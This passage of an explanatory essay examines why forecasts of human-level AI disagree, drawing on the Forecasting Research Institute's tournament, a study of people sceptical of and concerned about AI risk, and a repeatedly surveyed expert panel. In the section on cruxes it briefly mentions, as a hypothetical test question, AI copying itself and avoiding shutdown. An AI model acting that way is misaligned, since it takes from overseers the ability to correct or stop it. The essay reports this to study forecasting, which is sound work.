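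In support of this explanation, Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how worried others were, much as many AI researchers seem to overestimate how much their colleagues agree with them about HLMI. The explanation fits the premise that forecasters of HLMI get too little feedback, but it accounts only for why people keep a view, not for where they got it.

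The tournament may also have been a weak test of whether argument brings forecasters together. About half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants later said that people were putting in less effort by the time the two groups exchanged views, and that written comment threads were a poor way to discuss such a complicated subject.

#### Forecasts after four months of argument

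A survey after the tournament suggests that many participants answered inconsistently, although they had spent months on forecasting and should have been less sensitive to wording than people who fill in a survey in 12 minutes. Among the experts, about 36% gave at least a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, but about 61% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among the superforecasters, the shares were 26% and 38%. Two extra years can't explain such differences. Participants may have taken less care because the organisers offered no reward for accuracy in this survey, but a lack of prior thought is unlikely to be the only reason that answers about AI are unstable.

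The experts were reluctant to move towards the superforecasters, and their forecasts of AI progress have so far been the more accurate of the two. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave what happened an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. A compromise between the two groups in 2022 would therefore have increased agreement but made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

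### A collaboration between people who disagreed about risk

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again, with fewer people and much more discussion. This project was about how dangerous AI is, not when HLMI will arrive, so it can show how well argument settles some disagreements about AI, but not those about dates.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant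 spent 31.

Each side forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Not all of this small change was due to the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public gave AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

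Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so they hadn't simply misunderstood each other. They also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. The organisers asked them to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5.

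The groups agreed about much of the longer-term future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They could still have disagreed about when this would happen, since a person who expects such AI in 2035 and one who expects it in 2085 could both give 90% for 2100. The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and the sceptics gave 2450.

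#### Why they stayed apart

Much of the remaining disagreement came from assumptions that had little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics doubted were very useful for forecasting.

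Different starting points can keep people apart even if they agree about what each new fact means. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

The sceptics' final forecast of 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, and the concerned group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose both groups learn something that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The sceptics' forecast rises to 1.2% and the concerned group's to 71%. Both groups have reacted identically to the evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 20 to 70 percentage points. To reach the concerned group's original 20%, the sceptics would need evidence about 200 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one, which eight weeks of reading is unlikely to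 provide.

The starting points could be cultural. Superforecasters and effective altruists belong to different communities, which may reward different styles of argument. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably follow their peers because, if people they trust changed their minds, surprising new information must have appeared. They acknowledge that participants might instead be deferring to their peers, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

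Personality might also explain the disagreement. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and early reviewers of the report suggested that the concerned participants might be more open to new experience. The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed so strongly, so two ordinary AI researchers who forecast 2040 and 2060 and have never discussed why might converge much more easily.

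### The same people, asked again

AI progress is another kind of shared information, and surveying the same people twice can test its effect. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 researchers across the 2016 and 2019 surveys. Although AI improved between the surveys, the group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, which lengthened the expected wait from 46 years to 57. The change was not statistically significant, and it can't be due to question format, because each researcher saw the same format both times.

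Other answers from 2019 did move earlier. Respondents gave a 50% chance that an AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that better language models may be the reason. Researchers could apparently notice progress on a narrow task without expecting HLMI any sooner. The panel's average date doesn't show whether its 49 members moved closer to each other. The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and the apparent narrowing of the regional gap in years are even less informative about convergence, because they compare different samples.

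#### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, is better suited to the purpose because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divide the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts:

total variation = average doubt within each person + disagreement between people

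Disagreement between forecasters accounted for roughly half of the variation, and individual forecasters' uncertainty accounted for the rest. Complete agreement would therefore remove only about half of the variation, unless whatever produced the agreement also made people surer of their answers.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer for the first time. It asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. It compared the average answers of people who took part both times.

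| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, but the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. The familiarity view would predict this if superforecasters followed AI closely during those nine months and most of the public didn't. The panel's monthly questions gave superforecasters a good reason to follow it, though they could also have picked up the experts' opinions.

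Individual participants changed their answers in different directions, although the same nine months of AI progress had been public. About 15% raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. Some may have drawn opposite conclusions from that progress, and others may never have had a stable answer.

The question was about impact, so it can't show whether dates converged. The same wave also asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming it arrives before 2100, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a date 14 years later than the experts did. The two projects used different definitions and samples, so it is unclear whether this reversal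 reflects a change of mind.

#### Agreement about the near future

People can agree on what AI can do now and still expect very different futures, as forecasts of how long a task AI can complete show. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, based on how many hours they take a human expert. When the spring survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Eight-hour tasks by |
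|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

All three groups expected the record to at least double within about eight months, and their answers for December were only half an hour apart. Going from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half more doublings. The superforecasters expected that within about two years, while the public's answers imply about another decade. The groups therefore seem to have disagreed much less about how fast AI was improving than about whether that pace would last. While the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

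People can also give the same number for different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the two groups made similar forecasts on most questions, but their written explanations revealed deep disagreements. Some saw high company valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble. Others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. If the valuations collapsed, these forecasters would presumably interpret the collapse differently, and their forecasts might diverge.

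#### Criticism of the panel's wording

One of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually say that each description fitted best. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours. Presenting this as the slowest option might have led respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would have.

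Bouchard also pointed out that the institute had reported the predicted shares as probabilities. A person might answer "30%" because they are certain that 30% of panellists will choose the slow scenario, or because they think 30% is the most likely figure. In either case, readers can't tell from that answer how probable the person thinks slow progress is. The institute corrected its description. Connacher Murphy, who helped write the panel's report, defended the scenarios themselves, noting that some people thought the slow one had already happened.

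Neither criticism directly affects the date of 2050, which comes from a separate question that did ask for a probability. But that question also depended on other people's opinions, because it asked when more than half of the panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Someone who expects the technology in 2040 but thinks experts will argue for five years about whether it counts should answer 2045. The panel's dates may therefore be somewhat later than the dates when its members expect the technology itself.

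The institute's reports on these waves compare experts, superforecasters and the public but give no results by country, so they can't show whether the forecasts of people educated in Asia and North America have moved closer together. A panel that follows the same people would be a good way to find out.

#### Evidence that settles a question

Feedback does seem to change forecasts when it is quick and hard to dispute. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's early forecasts had often assumed a pace about midway between the faster progress since 2024 and the older, slower trend. Todd had stopped doing this by the end of 2025 and reports that later forecasts were more accurate.

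The panel's experts also disagreed widely about whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter gave this an 81% chance and the least optimistic quarter 30%. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems in September 2026. Anyone who accepts that solution should now give a figure close to 100%, wherever they studied and however much they already knew about AI.

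A disagreement of this kind ends once people accept that the event has happened, so the disagreement about HLMI can't end this way until HLMI arrives. The proof is only partial evidence about machines that can do every task, and people can still disagree about how much it matters that an AI able to solve such a problem can't yet wire a house. The panel's latest published forecasts for artificial general intelligence predate the proof. If the institute asks the same people again, their answers will show whether such a visible success brings early and late forecasters closer together or moves both groups' forecasts earlier by a similar amount.
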